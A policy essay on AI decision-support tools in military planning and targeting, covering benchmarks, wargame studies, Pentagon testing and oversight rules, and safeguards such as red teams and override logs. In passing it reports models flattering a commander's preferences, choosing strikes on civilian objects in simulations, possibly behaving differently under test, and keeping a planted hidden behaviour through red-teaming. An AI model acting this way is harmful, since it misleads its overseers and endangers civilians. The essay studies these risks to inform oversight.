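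Srivatsan accepts that a model can generate surprising scenarios, and blames the failure on how headquarters rank and filter its output. He adds that sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, makes this worse. If a commander already favours air strikes, the model will produce arguments for them.

### What the experiments show

The first step, that models know doctrine, is only partly true. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested twenty models on writing mission analyses for ten invented crises. Each model received ten to twelve planning documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. Another model marked the analyses against 1,257 requirements that military planners had based on doctrine and the documents. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 per cent of the requirements.

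| Kind of requirement | Share met, all models together |
|---|---|
| Answer stated in one document | 58% |
| Answer combined from several facts | 49% |
| Judgement the planner must infer | 33% |
| Limits on what the force may do | 72% |
| Information the commander still needs | 31% |

The models were good at carrying forward what the documents said and poor at working out which decisions lay ahead. About six in ten of the failures were omissions. Models also treated uncertain reports as facts. When they listed what was known, they made, 44 per cent of the time, the mistakes that the planners had marked as traps. Later parts of a plan would then rely on unconfirmed claims.

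These scores do not show whether a model is better or worse than a staff, because no human team wrote a brief for comparison. When four of the planners marked the same 190 answers, they split evenly on 26. A score based on doctrine will also favour models that follow it, so developers who train towards the benchmark could strengthen the loop that Srivatsan describes.

Some results suggest that models' advice can conflict with doctrine. Drinkall had three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, play countries in 90 simulated crises. All three chose to attack civilian objects, which the law of war and American doctrine forbid. Breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5, and the models accepted more civilian harm as the crises went on. These models are old and had no special military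 training, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The differences between models still matter, because a headquarters' choice of model affects how much risk to civilians its draft plans are likely to contain.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw. If a staff used models that behaved this way to play the enemy, it would never see the enemy back down. Real leaders have backed down, and a plan may depend on giving them the chance. It is uncertain how far these results apply to a model drafting options for an officer, which is a different task from playing a head of state. Models may also answer differently in tests than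 in use, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests.

The third step is that staff accept advice that agrees with them. The evidence for this is indirect, and one experiment complicates the part about sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people made a range of decisions after consulting a measurably sycophantic model. Their choices became more alike, and more accurate where a right answer existed, and they felt more confident. Making the model more sycophantic caused choices to converge less, presumably because it left people closer to their own first opinions.

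Sycophancy therefore works against uniformity. A flattering model would let each headquarters keep its own bias, while a less flattering one might lead them all to the same plan. That plan might be better on average but easier for an enemy to predict. The hardening argument depends on officers accepting a plan more readily because it follows doctrine, and none of these experiments tested that.

A second model may not catch much of what the first one omits. The twenty models in the mission-analysis benchmark differed in their total scores, but all did worst on the judgements they had to infer. Two models could therefore agree because both had missed the same thing, much as one false radar track may have produced both of the matching reports that led to White's death.

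### The claims about the Iran war

Srivatsan presents the 2026 war with Iran as proof that the loop operates in practice. He claims that AI systems generated scenarios in which Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and attacked Gulf energy plants, but gave them a low probability because Iran had previously relied on allied militias. According to the article, the systems labelled these scenarios "Low Confidence" and left them in annexes.

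Both are claims about the contents of secret systems, and the article cites no output, briefing or annex from any of them. Its sources for the low probability are news and analysis of the closure's effects, general pieces on military AI, and a report on Israel's Lavender. Its source for the annexes is a commentary by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. Srivatsan consulted most of these sources in late March, about four weeks after the war began.

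Other explanations fit the same events. Human analysts who studied the same history could have made the same forecast, and leaders may have heard the warning and attacked anyway. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the systems' scenarios and scores, and the briefings commanders received.

The article's other two examples are real but show less than it claims. The strike on the school in Minab followed from an outdated record, a failure of data rather than doctrine. The figure of 42 targets an hour matches the first-day average, which does not measure review time.

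### AI in the doctrine office

The last step happens only if accepted text reaches the next model, and a route for that now exists. The Army's doctrine office at Fort Leavenworth is training all its writers to use AI. Stenson reports that it also plans to have an expert user in each division and is working on a tool designed for doctrine writers across the Army. According to Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, the writers use Pentagon-approved versions of Gemini and ChatGPT. They put 10 to 30 reports into a model and ask what the reports have in common, then look for matching ideas in existing manuals.

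People still write the manuals. In one case, a model produced three paragraphs and the writer kept one sentence. Writers checking line by line have caught invented sources, such as a 1994 article by a "Colonel Jones". But these checks don't reveal omissions, the most common failure in the planning benchmark, unless the reader knows what the text should include.

The loop also still takes in outside evidence. The Army uploads written versions of weekly briefings on the war in Ukraine to the databases that the tools search, so the models receive information on what works against a real enemy as well as older doctrine. No published evidence shows that AI has narrowed a manual. If it did, the effect could take years to appear, because manuals change slowly.

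A model might also give doctrine manuals more influence than they have now. Sjøgren never saw an officer in a NATO headquarters consult written doctrine. A planning assistant with excerpts from the manuals in its prompt would use them for every plan, which could correct bad habits or spread an outdated rule to every unit at once.

### The case for using models

A staff under time pressure may consider only two or three plans, and its habits limit which ones. In a 2025 series of experiments called DASH, the US Air Force tested whether AI could offer more options. In the second experiment, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked, for subtle reasons such as relying on a sensor unsuited to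 the weather. If an expert needed five minutes to check each plan, all ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff took to write their own.

The third experiment went better. In the Air Force's account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and took less than a minute, while 48 per cent of human plans were viable and human planning took about 19 minutes.

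That comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, in conditions that suited the tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately gave people problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the briefing data into a form its software could read. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Even so, people in real wars also face unfamiliar problems while tired, and a tool that retains everything in its briefing would help them.

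More plans are useful only if they differ in ways that matter. Ten variations on a flank attack share the same assumption, and a high viability score would not reveal it. But a staff can ask the same model to argue that the commander's preferred plan will fail. That argument is harder for junior officers to make, because criticizing a general's plan could hurt their careers.

Models can also make the past easier to search. Finding a historical example could once take a doctrine writer days, and the writers at Fort Leavenworth now use their tools to illustrate a point or find a pattern. The same tools could help writers look for contradictions, a task Holley thought was neglected. A writer who asks a model what thirty reports have in common could, in a few more seconds, also ask which of them contradict the manual.

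## Safeguards tried in the past and proposed for AI

Doctrine writers can ask a model for contrary evidence on their own initiative, but armed forces have also tried to make such checks routine by bringing in outside testers, appointing people to object and putting expiry dates on rules. Most of these safeguards are older than AI, and some have worked much better than others. American policy requires several of them for weapons but few for the software that helps people choose targets or draft plans.

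### What the current rules cover

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires weapons that choose their own targets to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before units receive them. Developers must test them in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and must seek new approval if the algorithms change so much that the first approval no longer applies.

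None of this applies to Maven or to a planning assistant, because the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to a presumption that such tools preserve human judgement because a person still orders the strike. They argue that the software has already narrowed the options before that person sees them.

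In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, that tells staff to adopt AI much faster. Officials must get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also requires officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data to justify the refusal within seven days. This could prevent errors like the one at Minab, where an analyst's correction sat in an unconnected system.

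In June, President Trump partly closed the gap with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that the memorandum named no office to make sure AI is reliable and provided no funding for the work. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) observed that people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The updated directive was due in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it.

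Congress may also act. The House Armed Services Committee's draft text for the 2027 defence act has one section on deploying AI models rapidly and another on updating policy for "Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems", a phrase broad enough to include decision support.

International rules are even more limited. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States never ratified the protocol, though the Pentagon's directive requires legal reviews of weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to treat decision-support systems as a "means or method of warfare" and review them too. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that covers decision support, but it is not binding. The European Union's AI Act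 exempts military systems.

### Validation by outsiders

Checking a tool against events works best when the checker doesn't answer to anyone who gains from a good result, as when Butt, from the War Cabinet secretariat, examined Bomber Command's photographs. But an independent checker can do little without data. The CIA, which was independent of the Air Force, cut the truck claims in Laos by 75 per cent but had no better count to offer. GAO's auditors could not say how often Patriot had worked in 1991 because the Army had not collected the evidence.

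The Pentagon had begun to collect that evidence for civilian deaths. In August 2022 it adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the plan's 11 objectives were mostly or partly complete by February 2025. The Army was building a database to hold reports of civilian harm from every command in one format, and it was due to go into use that October. Officials then proposed to shrink or abolish the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the Army had already stopped paying for the database, and the plan's steering committee had not met since December 2024.

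The Intercept (2026) reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires the Pentagon to run, also shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. The inspector general concluded that the department might now be unable to comply with its own civilian-harm policy. The Joint Staff disagreed and said that the department still met its legal duties.

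Commands reported their progress on the plan through an online tool with dashboards. A Pentagon policy official told the inspectors that the tool's data was incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff said it had checked the commands' documents, but the inspectors could not confirm this.

To validate a targeting system, an outsider would need a record for each strike of which software and version contributed, what it recommended, and what investigators later found on the ground. Someone other than the command that made the strike would have to keep this record. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon is instead developing an AI assistant to speed up civilian-harm assessments. The assistant could clear a backlog that nine people never will. But if it uses the same database as the targeting software, a school wrongly recorded as a barracks will also appear as a barracks in the assessment.

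### Accreditation and independent testing

Accreditation is an official decision that a model is acceptable for a stated purpose. It goes wrong when people remember that a model was approved but forget the purpose it was approved for. For example, the Air Force's blast tables would have deserved approval for predicting whether a factory would collapse, but not for estimating how many weapons the country needed.

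Language models are hard to fit to this idea, because one model may summarise reports in the morning and rank targets in the afternoon. They also change often, so testing may not keep up. If a company releases a model every three months and a full test takes five, each model will be replaced before its test is finished. Kane and Chaudhry call the old approach "test now, deploy forever" and think it is obsolete. CSET proposes that commanders authorise a tool for a particular time, place and context, and that units be required to recertify regularly and share their performance figures with data scientists and testers.

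Operational testing is meant to find out whether equipment will be useful in combat, beyond meeting its technical specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO. The Pentagon's office for this testing is DOT&E, and by law no weapon system can go into full production without its approval, according to CBS News. The Patriot record shows both the value of such an office and its limits. DOT&E reported three times that Patriot operators' training was inadequate, but the Army could keep fielding the system without fixing the training.

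In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30 and end its contractors' support within a week. He called much of its work redundant and said the cuts would save $300 million a year. Military Times (2026) puts the office's size before the cuts at 126 posts and CBS News at 118, while the figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. The office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, according to GAO. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons besides the loss of staff. Each remaining civilian post must still cover more programmes than before.

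GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls". The oversight gap is widest for equipment bought quickly. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects on the Pentagon's faster purchasing route, Military Times reports, and its staff warned that the services could use that route to avoid legally required testing.

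Some replacements are under way. The defence act for 2026 set up a team to design a standard assessment for AI models, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing until the assessment is ready. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose evaluation teams inside the combatant commands. These teams would see the tools in real use, which a test office in Washington rarely does. They would also work for the commanders who use the tools, as Bomber Command's scientists worked for Harris.

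### Whether slow testing costs lives

Hegseth has said that obstacles in testing and contracting are now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", in remarks published by Air University, the Air Force's centre for officer education. There is good historical support for this view. Coastal Command waited nearly a year after Williams's analysis for a firing mechanism suited to attacking visible U-boats. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise much of the current policy, still call the removal of many barriers to AI necessary and long overdue.

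Whether testing is worth the delay depends partly on how long a fault would otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose a new tool would save two lives a month, so that a six-month delay for testing would mean 12 more deaths. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance that the tool has a fault that would kill five people a month, and that the test would certainly find it. If users would otherwise take two years to notice the fault, skipping the test would cause 12 deaths on average, the same as the delay. If they would notice it within three months, skipping the test would cause one or two deaths on average, and fielding the tool early would clearly be better.

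The case for fielding tools quickly is strong where failures show up quickly. If an ammunition-planning tool sends shells to the wrong battery, people will notice the same day. The case is weak for target selection, where the military may learn of civilian deaths months later or never, and it became weaker when the Pentagon cut the staff who would have found out. Fielding tools first and correcting them later requires more monitoring than the old system did, but the Pentagon has had less monitoring since early 2025.

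Staff in the commands told the inspector general that protecting civilians helps the fighting force, because misidentified targets waste munitions, strain alliances and tie up staff in dealing with the consequences. Officials who worry about speed tend to see civilian protection as a burden on the force.

Skipping evaluation may not even speed up adoption. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model whose faults nobody has mapped, and work around it. Special operations troops in Somalia did this when they disconnected Maven. The Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and, according to Kane and Chaudhry, missed it.

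Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accepted that a smaller test office could mean quicker fielding, but they worried about losing an independent judge. Tests can be both quick and independent, and giving up independence to gain speed is risky.

### Red teams and assigned dissent

The 2022 plan on civilian harm gave red teams the job of preventing targeting staff from mistaking civilians or civilian buildings for military targets. The Army restarted its red-team school for this purpose, and the first course ran from August to October 2023. Army officials later told the inspector general that they had stopped funding the school's instructors.

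The experimental evidence for assigned dissent is encouraging but old and from outside the military. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, gave business cases to groups of students. Groups in which some members had to attack the proposal, or argue for an opposite plan, made better recommendations than groups that sought agreement. The groups that sought agreement were happier with their decisions and more eager to work together again, so a commander who chose a method by how well the staff got along would choose the weaker one.

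In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that someone who really disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. A language model told to criticise a plan is always role-playing, so these findings give some reason to prefer criticism from an officer who believes the plan is wrong and has permission to say so.

Red teams fail most often because someone else controls what they may do. In the Millennium Challenge war game, Van Riper's forces sank a fleet, and the controllers then told them when to switch on their radars. A red team for an AI system would need to see the prompt, the ranking rules and the options the software ranked low. It should also work without the model it is testing, since different models tended to omit the same things in the planning benchmark.

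In AI development, red teaming usually has the narrower meaning of trying to make a model misbehave or reveal its secrets. The president's June memorandum promotes such exercises with AI companies. Congress has also barred the Pentagon from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. These teams look for technical weaknesses, and their task does not require them to ask whether a plan rests on a false assumption about the enemy. Passing a red-team test also does not prove that a model is safe. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which a model with deliberately planted hidden behaviour kept it through adversarial testing.

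### Written assumptions

A staff can list each assumption behind a tool, the evidence that would overturn it, and the person who has to look for that evidence. The following invented example shows how such a list might begin for a targeting system.

| Assumption | Evidence that would overturn it | Who looks |
|---|---|---|
| A site recorded as military is still military | A newer image shows a separate entrance or a playground | Imagery analysts outside the targeting staff |
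| The detector wrongly flags 5% of civilian trucks | A hand count in the district finds 8% or more | The test team |
| Fewer enemy launches mean fewer launchers | Launchers appear in areas that nobody has struck | The red team |

The middle column is hard to fill in, and in past cases it was usually missing. Officials put off a decision on Brode's fire research for years by asking for more work, without settling how accurate a fire prediction would have to be. The East German additions to the list of war indicators left almost no room for the evidence that belongs in that column. By contrast, Mattis could reject specific claims in his memorandum because Joint Forces Command had published its method.

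No experiment shows how much writing down assumptions improves military decisions, so the evidence for the practice comes from cases like these. But a staff tends to list the assumptions it already doubts and omit the dangerous ones, which seem too obvious to mention. Someone from outside the staff should therefore help draw up the list.

An AI system makes the list longer and harder to complete, because a learned model's assumptions lie partly in its training data. The Pentagon's principles for AI in weapons call for "explicit, well-defined uses", and a similar statement for a planning tool would at least record the uses its designers intended. Operations and intelligence officers also need standard terms for degrees of certainty, and the civilian-harm plan told the Joint Staff to set them. The inspector general judged that the work so far might not do what the plan intended, and the Joint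 Staff disputed this. Without standard terms, "probable" on a targeting screen may mean different things to the analyst who wrote it and the officer who approves the strike.

### Expiry dates

Assumptions that are correct when written down can become false within a few years. An expiry date deals with this by making a rule or record lapse unless someone renews it. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive on autonomous weapons is valid only for a limited period. The Pentagon replaced the 2012 version in January 2023, and Human Rights Watch judged that the new one did not radically change the policy. The presidential order of June 2026 shortened the interval to a year.

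Scheduled reviews can become a formality, as they did when analysts in Saigon copied old enemy strength figures. To prevent this, a record has to become unusable if no one reviews it by the scheduled date.

For targeting software, the most useful expiry date would be on the label that marks a site as military. After that date, the software would stop recommending the site until an analyst had looked at a recent image. If a command kept 20,000 sites and re-examined each one every 180 days, it would review about 111 a day. At 15 minutes each, the work would take about 28 hours a day, or four analysts on eight-hour shifts. The military record for the school in Minab was wrong for nearly seven years after an analyst noted the change. Under this rule, the label would have expired more than a dozen times before the strike, although a tired analyst could still have renewed it without noticing the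 football pitch.

The same idea suits accreditation. Approval of a language model could lapse when the vendor changes the model, the unit moves to another theatre, or a fixed number of months passes, whichever comes first. This conflicts with the 30-day target for new models unless the recheck is quick, which is a reason to prepare a standard set of test questions in advance.

### Records of overrides

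Software can easily record each recommendation, what the person decided, how long the decision took and the reason given. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want such logs for targeting systems, along with a readable account of the model's reasoning and a named individual accountable for each engagement. CSET proposes that each unit have an officer to collect reports of AI errors, much as safety officers already do for accidents.

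An override rate alone is a poor measure of how well people catch a tool's errors. For example, two hypothetical headquarters could each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each reject 60, yet one could reject far more of the wrong ones than the other.

| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 45 | 10 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 15 | 50 |
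| Wrong recommendations accepted | 5 | 40 |

Both reject 6 per cent of recommendations, but the first catches nine in ten of the wrong ones and the second catches only one in five. Override records can't show this difference unless someone later finds out which recommendations were wrong, so they depend on the outside validation that the Pentagon has been cutting.

A target for overrides would also spoil the measure, because an officer who had to reject 5 per cent of recommendations would reject the ones easiest to explain. At present, pressure to keep overrides low is more likely. Under the January memorandum, officials must measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect the mission, and decide future funding mainly on those figures. Hegseth also told them to review the resources of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. A commander who wants to keep a tool's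 funding has little reason to report how often the staff ignored it. Body counts in Vietnam created much the same pressure through their effect on careers, and usage is even easier to increase.

### Automation bias and training with wrong outputs

Psychologists were measuring automation bias long before language models existed. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it missed the event about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, most followed it even though the instruments contradicted it.

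*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a more military task, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, in some cases with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore move soldiers from slight distrust to over-reliance.

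More recent work with language models supports that concern. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed about 20 hours of training in AI. Half received model advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice was sound. The sample is small, and doctors reading case notes work under different conditions from officers choosing targets under fire. Still, wrong advice lowered the scores of qualified doctors who had been trained to use AI.

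The study's method, planting errors to see who caught them, could also be used for training. Hawley's hard-case drills for Patriot crews rested on a similar idea. According to the inspector general, the Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the most sensitive American raids, developed its own training on cognitive bias and required it in mission rehearsals and before deployment. The inspector general also recommended that the Joint Staff share sample bias training with all the commands, many of which have not carried out strikes recently. CSET wants operators involved in lethal operations to pass an examination before they use these systems, and the examination could easily include wrong outputs.

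Instructors can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones a staff misses. Suppose an instructor adds 20 false entries to a list of targets, and the reviewers catch 12 of them, or 60 per cent, along with 18 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the 18 are about 60 per cent of the total, so the list had about 30 real errors and about 12 remain. If the planted errors are too obvious, such as a hospital marked as a tank depot, the estimate of missed errors will be too low. The best errors to plant are therefore real mistakes from earlier operations, which an incident database could supply.

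Planted errors in a live system could cause the harm they are meant to prevent, so they belong in exercises, or in a review stage where software removes them before anyone can act on them. Too many planted errors would also teach crews to reject sound warnings, which Hawley called under-trust.

### Trials that withhold a score

None of these safeguards shows whether a tool's advice improves decisions. The most direct way to find out is to withhold the advice in randomly chosen cases and compare the results. The rounding of hamlet scores in Vietnam made a comparison like this possible by accident.

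A command could run such a trial by randomising when reviewers see the software's ranking, rather than which sites it bombs. Reviewers would see the ranking from the start for half of the proposed targets, and only after judging the evidence for the other half. Every target would still pass through the normal legal and intelligence checks before any strike. The trial would measure how many mislabelled sites reviewers caught at first look in each group. If they caught fewer when they saw the ranking from the start, that would be direct evidence of over-reliance.

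The size of the trial depends on how rare the errors are. If reviewers wrongly pass 2 per cent of all targets when they see the ranking and 1 per cent when they don't, a command would need about 2,300 targets in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The war with Iran would have supplied enough targets, since Kane and Chaudhry count 13,000 strikes in 38 days. A smaller headquarters could run the trial as an exercise with planted errors. If reviewers missed 30 per cent of the planted errors when they saw the ranking and 20 per cent when they didn't, about 290 in each group would be enough.

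Commanders will object that withholding a useful score, even for a few minutes, could get people killed when a launcher is about to move. They could exclude urgent targets and run the trial on the deliberate list, which staff have days to review. A harder problem is that people outside the trial will learn or guess which targets the software favours. The method also works only for questions whose answers can be checked within weeks, such as whether reviewers notice when a proposed target is a school. It could not show whether the campaign is making the enemy more willing to negotiate, because there is only one enemy government and no second war to compare it with.
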